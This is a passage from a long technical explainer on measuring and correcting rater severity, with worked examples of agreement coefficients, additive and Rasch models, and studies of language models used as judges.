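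Judo has a different system, in which two judges must publicly correct a higher-status referee's score if they disagree with it. *Judges in judo conform to the referee because of the reactive feedback* reports an experiment in which this system also led to conformity. If judges follow one senior colleague, that person's bias can spread to the whole panel.

Language models can also react to others' opinions, though they don't always follow them. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six models rate the same answers with and without seeing what other participants had said about the question. One model, Mistral-7B, tended to raise its ratings when the other participants were all correct and lower them when they were all wrong. Four models did the opposite on the same questions. The other participants were answering the question, not grading, so this is only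 a limited parallel to conformity among judges. It still suggests that graders should not see one another's opinions if an auditor wants to treat their scores as separate evidence.

### Recalibrating language models to their own consensus

Engineers can also deliberately move language models' scores towards a consensus. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, studied ten models that compared pairs of answers, including their own. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, in which a model gains points when its answer wins a comparison. Without using human verdicts, Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to adjust how much each comparison counted, so that the judges' ratings moved closer to their average.

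On 100 new prompts, this reduced the spread between judges by 63.4%. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. The original consensus already had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, so the gain came from making individual judges more like that consensus.

Closer agreement did not always mean better ratings. The full method takes into account how closely each answer resembles the judge's own, which helps it correct for judges who favour their own style. Without that information, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, below its starting value. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus".

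They also prove mathematically that moving judges towards their average cannot increase the total size of their biases. However, the total may not fall either. In World 1, the four judges' biases are +10, +5, +5 and 0, which total 20. If all four adopt the consensus, each has a bias of +5, and the total is still 20. The total falls only if some judges are too lenient and others too severe, so that their biases partly cancel in the average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, their method may reinforce it.

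Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, use consensus to correct a form of differential severity in which a judge is unusually harsh or mild in a particular language. They predict a judge's average score in each language from the judge's average over all languages and the panel's average in that language, then subtract any difference between the actual average and the prediction. In their main data, the average score GPT-4o gave was about 21 points below the prediction in Spanish and about 12 points above it in English.

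In a separate test with five models and seven languages, the correction raised agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. However, a judge may differ from the others in one language because it is better at that language, and the method removes that difference too. It also cannot correct an error that all the judges share. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a panel that scores everything in Swahili five points too low, whose scores their method would leave unchanged. They conclude that correcting those scores would require human labels or another trusted reference from outside the panel.

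## What inter-rater agreement says about severity

Agreement statistics, which researchers often report as evidence that scores are sound, give one figure for a pair of judges or a whole panel rather than one for each judge, as comparison with a consensus does. Judges can agree in several ways. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, another page of the Facets manual, distinguishes raters who give the same scores, raters who agree about which performances are better, and raters who are equally severe, and recommends a different statistic for each.

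### How each coefficient treats a difference in severity

Percentage agreement is the share of comparisons in which two judges give the same score. In the running example, four judges form six pairs and each pair shares three essays, which makes 18 comparisons. Only B and C match, on all three essays, so agreement is 3 out of 18, or 17%. Differences in severity cause all the disagreement, because these judges make no random errors. A coarser scale can hide these differences. If the judges only pass or fail the essays, with a pass mark of 75, A and B agree on all three, although A is five points milder.

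Some agreement is luck. Two judges who each pass 90% of essays at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With a pass mark of 75, A passes two of the three essays and D passes one. They agree on two, so $p_o$ is 2/3. Chance agreement is 2/3 × 1/3 for passes plus 1/3 × 2/3 for fails, which is 4/9, so kappa is 0.40. A difference in severity therefore lowers kappa, but only if it changes some verdicts.

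Ordinary kappa treats a gap of one point and a gap of 50 points as equally bad. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily, usually by squaring them:

$\kappa_w = 1 - \dfrac{\text{average squared gap on the same item}}{\text{average squared gap if scores are paired at random}}$

A and D always differ by ten points, so the numerator is 100. Pairing each of A's scores with each of D's gives an average squared gap of 233, which is the denominator. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 100/233 = 0.57, and it would be 1 if A and D were equally severe.

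Krippendorff's alpha uses the same logic for any number of judges. It is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement within items to the disagreement among all the scores pooled. With squared differences, these are 33.3 and 172.7 for the four judges, so alpha is 0.81. Again, it is below 1 only because the judges differ in severity.

Correlation works differently. It subtracts each judge's own average before comparing the scores:

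$r = \dfrac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$

A constant bias shifts a judge's average by the same amount as each score, so it doesn't affect the correlation between judges. Every pair of judges in the example correlates at 1.0, including A and D. This is why the language models in Sunkavalli's audit could differ so much in severity yet correlate about equally with human scores.

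The intraclass correlation, or ICC, divides the variation in scores into parts due to items, judges and random error. It has two main forms:

consistency $= \dfrac{V_{items}}{V_{items} + V_{error}}$

absolute agreement $= \dfrac{V_{items}}{V_{items} + V_{judges} + V_{error}}$

In the example, the variance between essays is 100, the variance between judges is 16.7 and the error is zero. The consistency coefficient is 1.0 because it excludes differences between judges. The absolute-agreement coefficient includes them, so it is 100/116.7, or 0.86. If a paper reports "an ICC" without naming the form, readers therefore can't tell whether differences in severity could have affected the coefficient.

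| Coefficient | Value in the example | Do differences in severity lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement, all pairs | 17% | Yes, if they change the category |
| Cohen's kappa, A and D, pass or fail | 0.40 | Yes, if they change the verdict |
| Weighted kappa, A and D | 0.57 | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 | Yes |
| Correlation, any pair | 1.00 | No |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | No |
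| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.86 | Yes |

### Common bias, direction and size

Adding five points to all twelve scores would not change the gaps between judges or the spread of the essays. Every agreement coefficient calculated from the scores themselves would keep its value, so none of them can detect a bias that all the judges share.

Raising scores can lower the agreement figures in two cases. First, adding 20 points would take A's score for essay 3 past the top of the scale, so A would have to give essays 2 and 3 the same mark of 100, and the correlation between A and D would fall to 0.87. Second, higher scores can change pass-or-fail verdicts. If all scores rise by 10 points and the pass mark stays at 75, A passes every essay, D still fails one, and their kappa drops from 0.40 to 0. A set of better essays would have the same effects, so the lower figures are not evidence of leniency.

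Even a coefficient that responds to differences in severity doesn't show who is severe. If A and D swapped score sheets, every figure in the table would stay the same. In *Quality assessment of expert answers to lay questions about cystic fibrosis*, the raters' mean kappa was only 0.23 for the content of the answers and 0.11 for their form. These low values showed that the raters disagreed, but not how. The researchers then compared each rater with the group's mean and found two who clearly tended to score below it.

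An agreement coefficient also doesn't measure the size of the difference between judges, because it depends partly on how much the items vary. If the four judges' biases stay the same but the essays are 20 points apart instead of ten, the absolute-agreement coefficient rises from 0.86 to 0.96. If the essays are only two points apart, it falls to 0.19.

Agreement can also rise because judges make the same mistake. In the earlier case, all four judges give essay 3 ten extra points for its length. The extra points make the scores less accurate but raise the absolute-agreement coefficient from 0.67 to 0.86, because they increase the differences between essays without changing the differences between judges.

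Coefficients for a panel's average can be especially misleading. Averaging divides the variance due to judges and to error by the number of judges, so the absolute-agreement coefficient for the average of A, B, C and D is 0.96. With 100 judges and the same spread, it would be 0.998, even if the whole panel were five points too lenient. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a coefficient of this kind, 0.996, for nine people who rated 300 answers from language models, and concludes that variation among the raters is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between people and language models. The coefficient supports that conclusion but doesn't show that the nine raters had the right standard.

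### Agreement and accuracy in a Georgia writing test

If agreement between raters indicated accuracy in practice, examining bodies could use it as a cheap substitute for checking raters against experts. Wind (2012), in *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment*, tested whether it does, using a pilot of a writing examination in the US state of Georgia. Twenty trained raters scored all 365 essays for style, organisation, conventions and sentence formation on a four-point scale. A committee of six to eight experts supplied the reference scores. Wind counted a rating as accurate only if it equalled the committee's score.

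The raters' scores exactly matched one another about 58% of the time and matched the committee's about 68% of the time. Wind then examined which indices identified the accurate raters. The percentage of exact agreement correlated with an index of accuracy at 0.94, but a rater's average score correlated with it at only −0.13. In a separate analysis using a statistical model, accuracy correlated at −0.17 with severity and at −0.74 with outfit, a measure of how erratic a rater's scores were. Wind concluded that agreement and outfit provide information comparable to direct measures of accuracy.

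The correlation of 0.94 is weaker evidence than it looks. The accuracy index in that comparison measured how often a rater's accurate-or-inaccurate marks were the same as other raters' marks, not how often the rater's scores matched the committee's. Two raters who give an essay the same score must both be accurate or both be inaccurate, so agreement on scores automatically produces agreement on accuracy. Part of the correlation must therefore be a statistical artefact, although Wind writes that it is not.

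For the same reason, a rater's second percentage should never be lower than the first. Yet the thesis gives 59.3% and 57.5% for rater 15, which suggests that some raters are mislabelled in its tables. Correlating the printed columns gives about 0.03 instead of 0.94, and for outfit about −0.34 instead of −0.74.

The weak results for severity don't show that severity had no effect on accuracy either. Raters who mark too low and raters who mark too high both miss the committee's scores, so accuracy would be highest among the raters in the middle. A straight-line correlation between severity and accuracy could then be close to zero even if severity caused most of the errors. The accuracy marks also don't record whether a wrong score was too high or too low, so they can't show whether the 20 raters as a group were milder than the committee.

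### Twenty-one language models as judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, examined how developers validate language models as judges. They tested 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts in 118 runs. The models compared pairs of answers from three test sets. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

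On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict in 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because a judge can prefer either answer or declare a tie. Chance agreement at that rate explains only part of the gap. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time. Correcting that figure for chance agreement of one third gives a kappa of about 0.77, but the published value is 0.51. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, so ties probably account for much of the remaining gap. An auditor comparing the two figures needs to know whether they cover the same items.

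Agreement with people's preferences also distinguished poorly between the judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o had similar kappas on MT-Bench, 0.49 and 0.45. On JudgeBench, where the answers can be checked, their kappas were 0.88 and 0.31. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench.

A judge can repeat its verdicts reliably and still make a systematic error. Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons several times and measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement, 0.992, but was also the most biased by the order of the answers. Across comparisons shown in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, whereas a judge without this bias would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a self-agreement of 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time.

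A preference for one position differs from severity because choosing the better of two answers involves no score that could be too high or too low. But high agreement can hide either fault, since a judge that makes the same error every time agrees perfectly with itself. Norman and colleagues could measure the position bias because they knew that swapping two answers does not change their quality, much as Xu and colleagues knew that their terse and elaborate versions were equally good. Norman and colleagues recommend that developers report kappa beside any percentage, swap the order of answers, repeat each test at least three times and use at least two kinds of test set.

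### Human agreement as a benchmark

Researchers who use a language model as a judge often argue that it is good enough if it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, make the most thorough case for this. They took one classification task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three authors, all doctoral students, labelled the texts using the same written instructions. The authors did not discuss difficult cases, so that they would have no information the models lacked.

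Except for one older model, the language models agreed with the three authors about as well as the authors agreed with each other. The models also disagreed among themselves on the texts the authors disagreed on, and clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues infer that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that a model that disagrees with a person is not necessarily wrong. They add that some texts may have no single correct label.

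This is a fair test of whether a model can replace one more human coder. If a research team would accept a second trained coder's labels without proof that they were correct, it has little reason to demand such proof for a model's labels. Requiring a model to reach 0.9 agreement with one person would be odd if another person reaches only 0.6.

Equal agreement does not guarantee equal severity. Suppose that two people each pass 50 of 100 essays. They both pass the same 40, both fail another 40, and each pass ten that the other fails. They agree on 80 essays, and their kappa is 0.60. A model passes only 30 essays, all from the 40 that both people passed. It also agrees with each person on 80 essays, with a kappa of 0.60. Judged by kappa, the model could replace either person, but 20 more students would fail. The two people's disagreements cancel out in the number of passes, but whenever the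 model disagrees with a person, it fails an essay that the person passed. Krippendorff's alpha would hardly help, since it is 0.60 between the two people and 0.59 between the model and either person.

The items on which the people agree can reveal more. In this example, the model fails ten of the 40 essays that both people passed and passes none that both failed. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in a real study, which used a language model to classify how chatbots respond when users challenge their answers. Overall, kappa was 0.67 between the model and an expert and 0.58 between two experts. On whether a chatbot had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, kappa was 0.52 between the model and an expert and 0.54 between the two experts. Alnasser and colleagues took this as a sign that the distinction itself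 was difficult.

But when the two experts agreed on one of these four labels, the model chose the same label only 44.9% of the time. Merging "maintained" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced" raised this to 85.2%. The model therefore seems to have applied a different standard from both experts when separating neighbouring categories, a difference that the two nearly equal kappas did not reveal.

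The correlations being compared must also come from averages of the same number of raters. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models' grammar and translation in many languages, reports that the average score from three model judges correlated with the average from three people at 0.78. It describes this as at least as high as the agreement among the people, but that figure, about 0.71, is the correlation between pairs of individuals. Averages contain less random error than single scores. If any two people correlate at 0.71, the averages of two separate groups of three people should correlate at about 0.88, which is higher than the model judges' 0.78. *M-GATE* also reports that the models scored 0.21 points lower than the people on average, a signed difference that no agreement coefficient provides.

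A signed difference does not show whether the people had the right standard. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, people and models followed instructions that the researchers had written with the help of a language model, based on descriptions in the original articles. If those instructions had defined a category too broadly, both people and models would have applied the label too often, and they could still have agreed just as much. The researchers acknowledged the quality of the instructions as a limitation, and obtained similar results with the more detailed original instructions from three studies. This makes it less likely that their findings depend on how they wrote the instructions, but cannot rule out a bias that people and models share when they follow the original ones.

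## Statistical models that estimate severity and quality together

When judges score different items, a judge's raw average reflects both the judge's severity and the quality of the items. The judge's deviation from the consensus also depends on which other judges scored those items. A statistical model can estimate every judge's severity and every item's quality together, so that each estimate accounts for the others.

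### Fitting the additive model by least squares

Suppose that judges P, Q and R mark three essays, and that each pair of judges has one essay in common.

| Essay | P | Q | R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 50 | – | 52 |
| 2 | – | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| 3 | 67 | – | 56 | 61.5 |

P gave the higher mark on both essays that P shared with a colleague. P looks like the harshest judge by average mark (60.5, against 65 for Q and 66 for R) only because P did not mark essay 2, the best of the three.

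Least squares finds the essay values and judge biases that minimize the sum of squared errors in the additive model. In the solution, each essay's value is the average of its scores after subtracting the judges' biases, and each judge's bias is the average amount by which that judge's scores exceed the essays' values.

A computer can find the solution by applying the two rules in turn. If it starts by assuming that nobody is biased, the essays' values are their plain averages of 52, 78 and 61.5. P's scores exceed these by 2 and 5.5, so P's bias is +3.75. Q's is 0 and R's is −3.75. These first estimates are just the judges' deviations from the consensus. Subtracting them from the scores changes the essays' values to 50.1, 79.9 and 61.5, which raises P's bias to +4.69. After a few more rounds the biases settle at +5, 0 and −5, and the values at 49.5, 80.5 and 61.5. P is the mildest judge and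 R the harshest, the reverse of their order by raw average.

The scores do not fit the model perfectly. P is 4 points above Q on essay 1, and Q is 4 points above R on essay 2, so P should be 8 points above R on essay 3. The actual gap is 11. Least squares spreads the 3-point discrepancy evenly, giving fitted gaps of 5, 5 and 10 and leaving every score half a point from its fitted value. The biases sum to zero because the calculation started from zero, and any other starting point would have shifted them all by the same amount.

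### How much calibration helps

Statisticians call this method additive incomplete block analysis. MacKay and colleagues extend it by asking assessors to state how uncertain they are about each score. They weight each score by one divided by the square of its uncertainty, so a score with an uncertainty of 5 points counts nine times as much as one with an uncertainty of 15.

A simulation compared the methods on data with known true values. In each of 100 runs, 15 assessors scored 3,000 items. The items' true values averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 15. The assessors' biases also had a standard deviation of 15, and the random errors had a standard deviation of 5, 10 or 15. With two assessors per item, simple averaging missed the true value by about 10 points on average. Reducing this error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item with simple averaging, but only two or three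 with additive block analysis. Using the stated uncertainties reduced the error by about one more point.

The simulated biases came from a distribution with a mean of zero, but the average of 15 such biases typically lies about 3 points above or below zero. Calibration leaves that error in every item's value, which may partly explain why using more than four assessors per item brought little further improvement. If the distribution had had a mean of +10, the calibrated values would have been about 10 points too high, however many assessors scored each item.

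The results on real data were less decisive. In the competition for research grants, two assessors scored each of the 43 proposals and the top ten won funding. Calibration with stated uncertainties would have replaced five of the ten proposals that simple averaging selected. It fitted the scores much more closely than averaging did, but partly because it has more parameters. A Bayesian comparison that allows for this could not establish which method was best. The calibrated values were uncertain by about 8 points, so only the top three proposals could be placed in the top ten with reasonable confidence. MacKay and colleagues conclude that the competition needed a better design.

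### The many-facet Rasch model

The additive model treats scores as points on an even scale. Many judges instead choose from a few ordered categories, such as "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent", and the step from "poor" to "fair" may be larger than the step from "good" to "excellent". A bias also can't raise a score that is already in the top category. The many-facet Rasch model, which the Facets program fits, handles this by modelling the probability of each category. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, give its basic form as

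$\ln\dfrac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = B_n - D_i - C_j - F_k$

The left side compares the probability that judge $j$ gives item $n$ category $k$ on task $i$ with the probability of the next lower category. On the right are four terms:

- $B_n$ is the quality of the item, or the ability of the person who produced it.
- $D_i$ is the difficulty of the task or scoring criterion. For example, high marks for argument may be harder to earn than high marks for spelling.
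- $C_j$ is the judge's severity. A higher number means a harsher judge, the opposite of the bias $b_j$ in the additive model.
- $F_k$ is the threshold for category $k$, which is how hard it is to move up into that category from the one below.

All four terms are in logits. A logit is a unit of log-odds, which here is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the higher category's probability to the lower's. At 0 logits the two categories are equally likely. The higher category has a 73% chance against the lower at 1 logit, 88% at 2 logits and 95% at 3 logits.

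Suppose that an essay's quality is 1.5, the criterion's difficulty is 0.5 and the threshold between "fair" and "good" is 0. For a judge with a severity of 1, the log-odds of "good" over "fair" are 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 − 0 = 0, so the two ratings are equally likely. For a judge with a severity of −1, the log-odds are 2, so the chance of "good" over "fair" is 88%. If the essay's quality were 4.5, the log-odds for the two judges would be 3 and 5, and the chances would be 95% and 99%. The same two-logit difference in severity therefore changes the probability much more for an essay near the boundary between the two ratings.

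A common extension gives each judge separate thresholds between score categories. A judge with central tendency, who overuses the middle categories, has widely spaced thresholds because those categories cover a large range of quality. The model can then distinguish a severe judge from one who merely avoids the top of the scale.

The shift argument applies here as well, so analysts usually set the judges' average severity to zero.

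#### Fit statistics

After fitting the model, the analyst checks how well each judge's ratings match its predictions. For each rating, the program subtracts the expected rating from the actual one and divides by the standard deviation that the model predicts. A judge's outfit is the average of the squares of these numbers. A related statistic, infit, gives more weight to ratings that were harder to predict, so one very surprising rating affects it less than it affects outfit.

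Both statistics should be close to 1. A higher value indicates an erratic judge, and a lower value indicates ratings that vary less than the model predicts. Niu and colleagues mention two rules of thumb for the acceptable range, 0.5 to 1.5 for most purposes and 0.7 to 1.3 when the stakes are high.

These statistics measure consistency, not severity. A judge who is always two logits harsher than the others can have perfect fit, because the severity term already accounts for the low ratings. Fit also does not reveal severity that all the judges share.

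#### Anchoring

Anchoring sets the zero point using values from outside the current scores, instead of by convention. The analyst fixes the quality of some items, or the severity of some judges, and estimates everything else relative to them. In the three-essay example, suppose essay 1 is an anchor item with its quality fixed at 55. Every essay's value then rises by 5.5, and the judges' biases become −0.5, −5.5 and −10.5, so P is now almost unbiased and R is very severe.

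If the anchor values come from an earlier panel's scores, however, they carry that panel's common bias into the new results.

### Repeated ratings, consensus and drift

The standard Rasch model overstates the precision of its ability estimates when several judges rate the same piece of work, because it treats each rating as new evidence about the person's ability. If 100 judges rate one essay, the estimate of the writer's ability appears extremely precise, even though the writer may have written that essay on a bad day.

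*The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) corrects this by dividing the process into two stages. First, a person's ability determines the probability of each "ideal rating" for an answer, which is the category an unbiased, perfectly consistent rater would choose. Second, each rater's actual ratings scatter around the ideal rating plus that rater's bias. The amount of scatter differs between raters, which separates severity from inconsistency. A negative bias here means severity, unlike in Facets.

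Patz and colleagues applied the model to a mathematics test in Florida, in which 38 raters marked 557 pupils' answers to 11 questions and each answer received six ratings. The model fitted these data far better than the standard Rasch model did. For the five pupils whose results they report in detail, raising the number of questions from three to 11 narrowed the average margin around estimated ability from 2.47 logits to 1.71. Raising the number of ratings per answer from two to six then narrowed it only to 1.69, because extra ratings can improve the estimate of each answer's quality but do not provide more answers from which to judge the pupil's ability.

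One rater had a bias of −0.64 and was therefore most likely to score answers one category below the ideal rating. Of the 38 estimated biases, 35 were negative. This doesn't show that the raters as a group were harsher than the scoring rules required, because the model estimates the ideal ratings from the same raters' scores and an assumption about the shape of their errors. Patz and colleagues describe the ideal rating as essentially a "consensus rating".

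Cultural consensus theory explicitly links truth to consensus. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder introduced it in 1986 for researchers who question members of a community without knowing the community's answers. In the simplest version, an informant either knows the answer to a yes-or-no question or guesses. Two informants agree whenever both know the answer, and half the time otherwise. Their rate of agreement therefore depends on the product of their chances of knowing, and with three informants the researcher can work out each one's chance. The method then gives more weight to the answers of better-informed people. Later versions for numerical ratings also estimate each informant's tendency to answer too high or too low.

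The theory also tests whether the group has a consensus. If everyone draws on the same set of answers, one dominant factor should explain their agreement. A common rule requires the first factor to be at least three times as large as the second. An anthropologist may want to know exactly what the community believes. When a panel scores essays or gymnastics, however, its shared opinion may differ from what the rules require.

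All the models so far assume that a judge's severity stays constant. A model of severity drift gives each judge a separate bias for each day, or one that changes steadily over time. If R's marks on shared essays fall three points relative to colleagues' marks between Monday and Friday, R has become harsher relative to them. If everybody's marks fall three points, either the whole panel has become harsher or Friday's essays are worse.

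If judges mark some of Monday's essays again on Friday without recognising them, the scores can show whether their standards have changed, but not whether the original standard was right. Patz and colleagues describe the same practice over longer periods, with examining bodies using answers from earlier years to monitor changes in marking.

### Uses on AI evaluation data

Researchers now apply these statistical models to both people and language models that rate AI systems. The meaning of the results depends on what fixes the zero point.

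*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and the first three sentences of each article. Fifteen raters scored them from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. By raw averages, T5 produced the best summaries of any language model. After a Rasch adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human writers. The adjustment also showed that one rater was both severe and reluctant to use the ends of the scale.

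The new ranking is less secure than the finding about that rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each of the 19 sources because they could not estimate a single model for all of them. Each model has its own zero point, and they don't state how they set it or how they put the results on a common scale. If each model sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, a source with harsher raters still gets lower estimates.

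Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of every article they read, so a rater's constant severity should have affected all the sources about equally and hardly changed their order. The new order may instead reflect raters who were harsher on some sources than on others, the change from points to logits, or the separate zero points. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present the work as a proof of concept.

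Niu and colleagues applied a Rasch model to DICES, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They analysed answers from five raters, who had each answered six questions about the safety of the same 100 conversations. The raters' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. This gap of 2.49 logits means that the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories were about 12 times as great for the least severe rater as for the most severe. High scores meant harm, as in Sachdeva and Boudol's hate-speech ratings, so the most "severe" rater reported the least harm.

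Nobody knew how harmful any of these conversations was, so the zero point is a convention. The conversations' estimates lie on both sides of zero while those for all six questions lie above it, which suggests that zero is set at the average conversation. The rater at 1.66 was therefore far from the other raters, but not necessarily wrong. DICES includes raters from different backgrounds in order to record different views of safety, and Niu and colleagues caution against treating all the disagreement as error.

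*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian regression to evaluate language models and their graders together. The regression can include terms for who graded an answer, which model wrote it, how long it was, and whether a grader favours a particular model. In the simplest version, with one person and one LLM grader, grader bias is measured from the midpoint between them. With more graders, it is measured from their average. A further version estimates separate averages for people and LLM graders and uses the human average as the standard, on the assumption that human scores are a form of ground truth.

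The regression can also explain a low agreement coefficient. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. When they subtracted each grader's estimated severity and simulated new scores, alpha rose substantially, which showed that most of the disagreement came from constant differences in severity. All their examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but provide no evidence about real LLM graders.

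Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, presented a model for pairwise comparisons at the machine-learning conference ICML. The probability that judge $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ is

$P = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two models' scores and $\gamma_k$ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality. If two models are half a point apart, a judge with a sensitivity of 3.5 prefers the better one 85% of the time, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.05 does so only 51% of the time. The first judge's verdicts therefore have much more influence on the ranking. To fix the scale, the models' scores must sum to zero and the logarithms of the judges' sensitivities must also sum to zero.

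The model has no term for severity, because judges choose between answers instead of scoring them. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, allowing for each judge's sensitivity raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. A judge's sensitivity measures agreement with the judges' joint ranking, and Xu, Tan and colleagues warn that it does not measure correctness. If most judges shared a preference for long answers, a judge who rightly ignored length would appear insensitive and lose influence. Xu, Tan and colleagues leave such shared biases to future work.

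*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar statistical model that adds terms for the order of the answers and for each judge's preference for particular LLMs. The goal is to estimate an LLM's ability in a way that doesn't depend on which judges assessed it.

### When the models fail

#### Lenient judges who receive better items

Giving some judges better items does not in itself cause a problem. In the three-essay example, P marked the weaker essays, but least squares still identified P as the mildest judge because it compared judges only on essays they shared.

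Severity estimates can change if the model treats items' true values as random draws from a single population, as many Bayesian and Rasch models do. Suppose one judge has a bias of +5 and scores essays that deserve 70 on average, while another has a bias of −5 and scores essays that deserve 60 on average. Their average scores are 75 and 55, but they differ by 10 points on the essays they share. Least squares estimates the difference in bias as 10 points. A random-draw model also uses the 20-point gap between the averages, so its estimate falls between 10 and 20. The fewer essays the judges share, the closer the estimate is to 20. An analyst can detect this effect by fitting the model with and without the random-draw assumption and comparing the estimates.

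Severity is harder to estimate when judges choose items they especially like. Someone who agrees to review only proposals on a favourite subject will seem lenient even on proposals that others also score, and the model will wrongly apply that leniency to everything the reviewer scores. Without scores from the same reviewer on other subjects, no diagnostic can reveal the mistake. Second ratings can create a related problem. Patz and colleagues note that if experts re-mark only certain answers, whether an answer has a second rating may carry information about the quality of the first rating.

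#### Severity that varies with quality

Suppose a judge scores weak essays five points too high and strong essays five points too low, and the only essays that colleagues also score are weak ones. The model estimates a bias of +5 and subtracts five points from all the judge's scores. This corrects the scores of the weak essays but leaves those of the strong essays ten points too low instead of five.

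If a judge compresses the scale and the shared essays cover the whole range of quality, a plot of the judge's errors against the essays' estimated values will slope downwards. Separate thresholds for each judge can then correct the compression. But if all the judges compress the scale in the same way, the essays simply look more alike than they are.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) examines a version of this problem in which a language model's accuracy as a judge depends on which model's answers it is grading. The judges' scores alone are then generally not enough to recover the true ranking of the models. One could assume that each judge is equally accurate for every model or, more weakly, allow its accuracy to differ only on its own answers.

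Adding a term for every suspected bias can also make a model less accurate. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge with no bias, a model with a bias term identified 79% of the best items, compared with 86% for a simpler model.

#### Sparse links

When few items link the judges, one mistake can affect many estimates. If P had mistakenly given essay 3 nine more points, the estimated gap between P and R would have grown by six points and the gap between P and Q by three, even though Q never marked that essay.

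Standard errors and checks of the design usually reveal weak links, but fit statistics may not. Without essay 3, only one essay would link each judge to the next, and the model would fit the four remaining scores perfectly even if some were wrong. Including essay 3 reveals that the scores are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

#### Judges who follow different criteria

All these models assume that judges place items on the same scale of quality. If half a panel rewards argument and the other half rewards style, the estimated quality is a mixture of the two in proportions that depend on who scored what. A judge who rewards style may then look severe only because the essays they shared with judges who reward argument were well argued but badly written.

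Analysts test whether a single scale suits the scores by looking for patterns in the residuals, the differences between the actual scores and the model's predictions. If the judges who reward style all score the same essays higher than the model predicts, their residuals will be correlated. In the DICES analysis, a separate factor analysis suggested that the six safety questions measured about three different things. Yet infit for all five raters was between 0.89 and 1.16, well within the accepted range. Raters can therefore be consistent by their own standards even when comparing them on a single scale makes little sense.

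Errors from a model fitted to six questions tend to have an average correlation of about −0.2 with one another, even if the questions have nothing in common beyond what the model captures, because the errors must roughly cancel out. The average correlation of −0.14 for the six DICES questions therefore may not support Niu and colleagues' suggestion that raters saw some kinds of harm as opposites. The factor analysis is better evidence that one overall safety score hides several different judgements.

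## Models that estimate error rates without a known truth

The additive and Rasch models need a convention or an anchor to set the zero point of severity, but latent-class models seem to need neither. They apply to items that belong to categories, such as essays that deserve either a pass or a fail, and treat each item's true category as an unobserved, or latent, class. They use only the judges' votes to estimate how often each judge passes work that deserves to fail (false passes) and fails work that deserves to pass (false fails). A judge with many false passes and few false fails is lenient, so these estimates are claims about absolute severity.

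### Dawid and Skene's alternating estimation

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known model of this kind for errors in patients' records. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The model assumes conditional independence, meaning that among items of the same true category, one rater's error makes another's neither more nor less likely.

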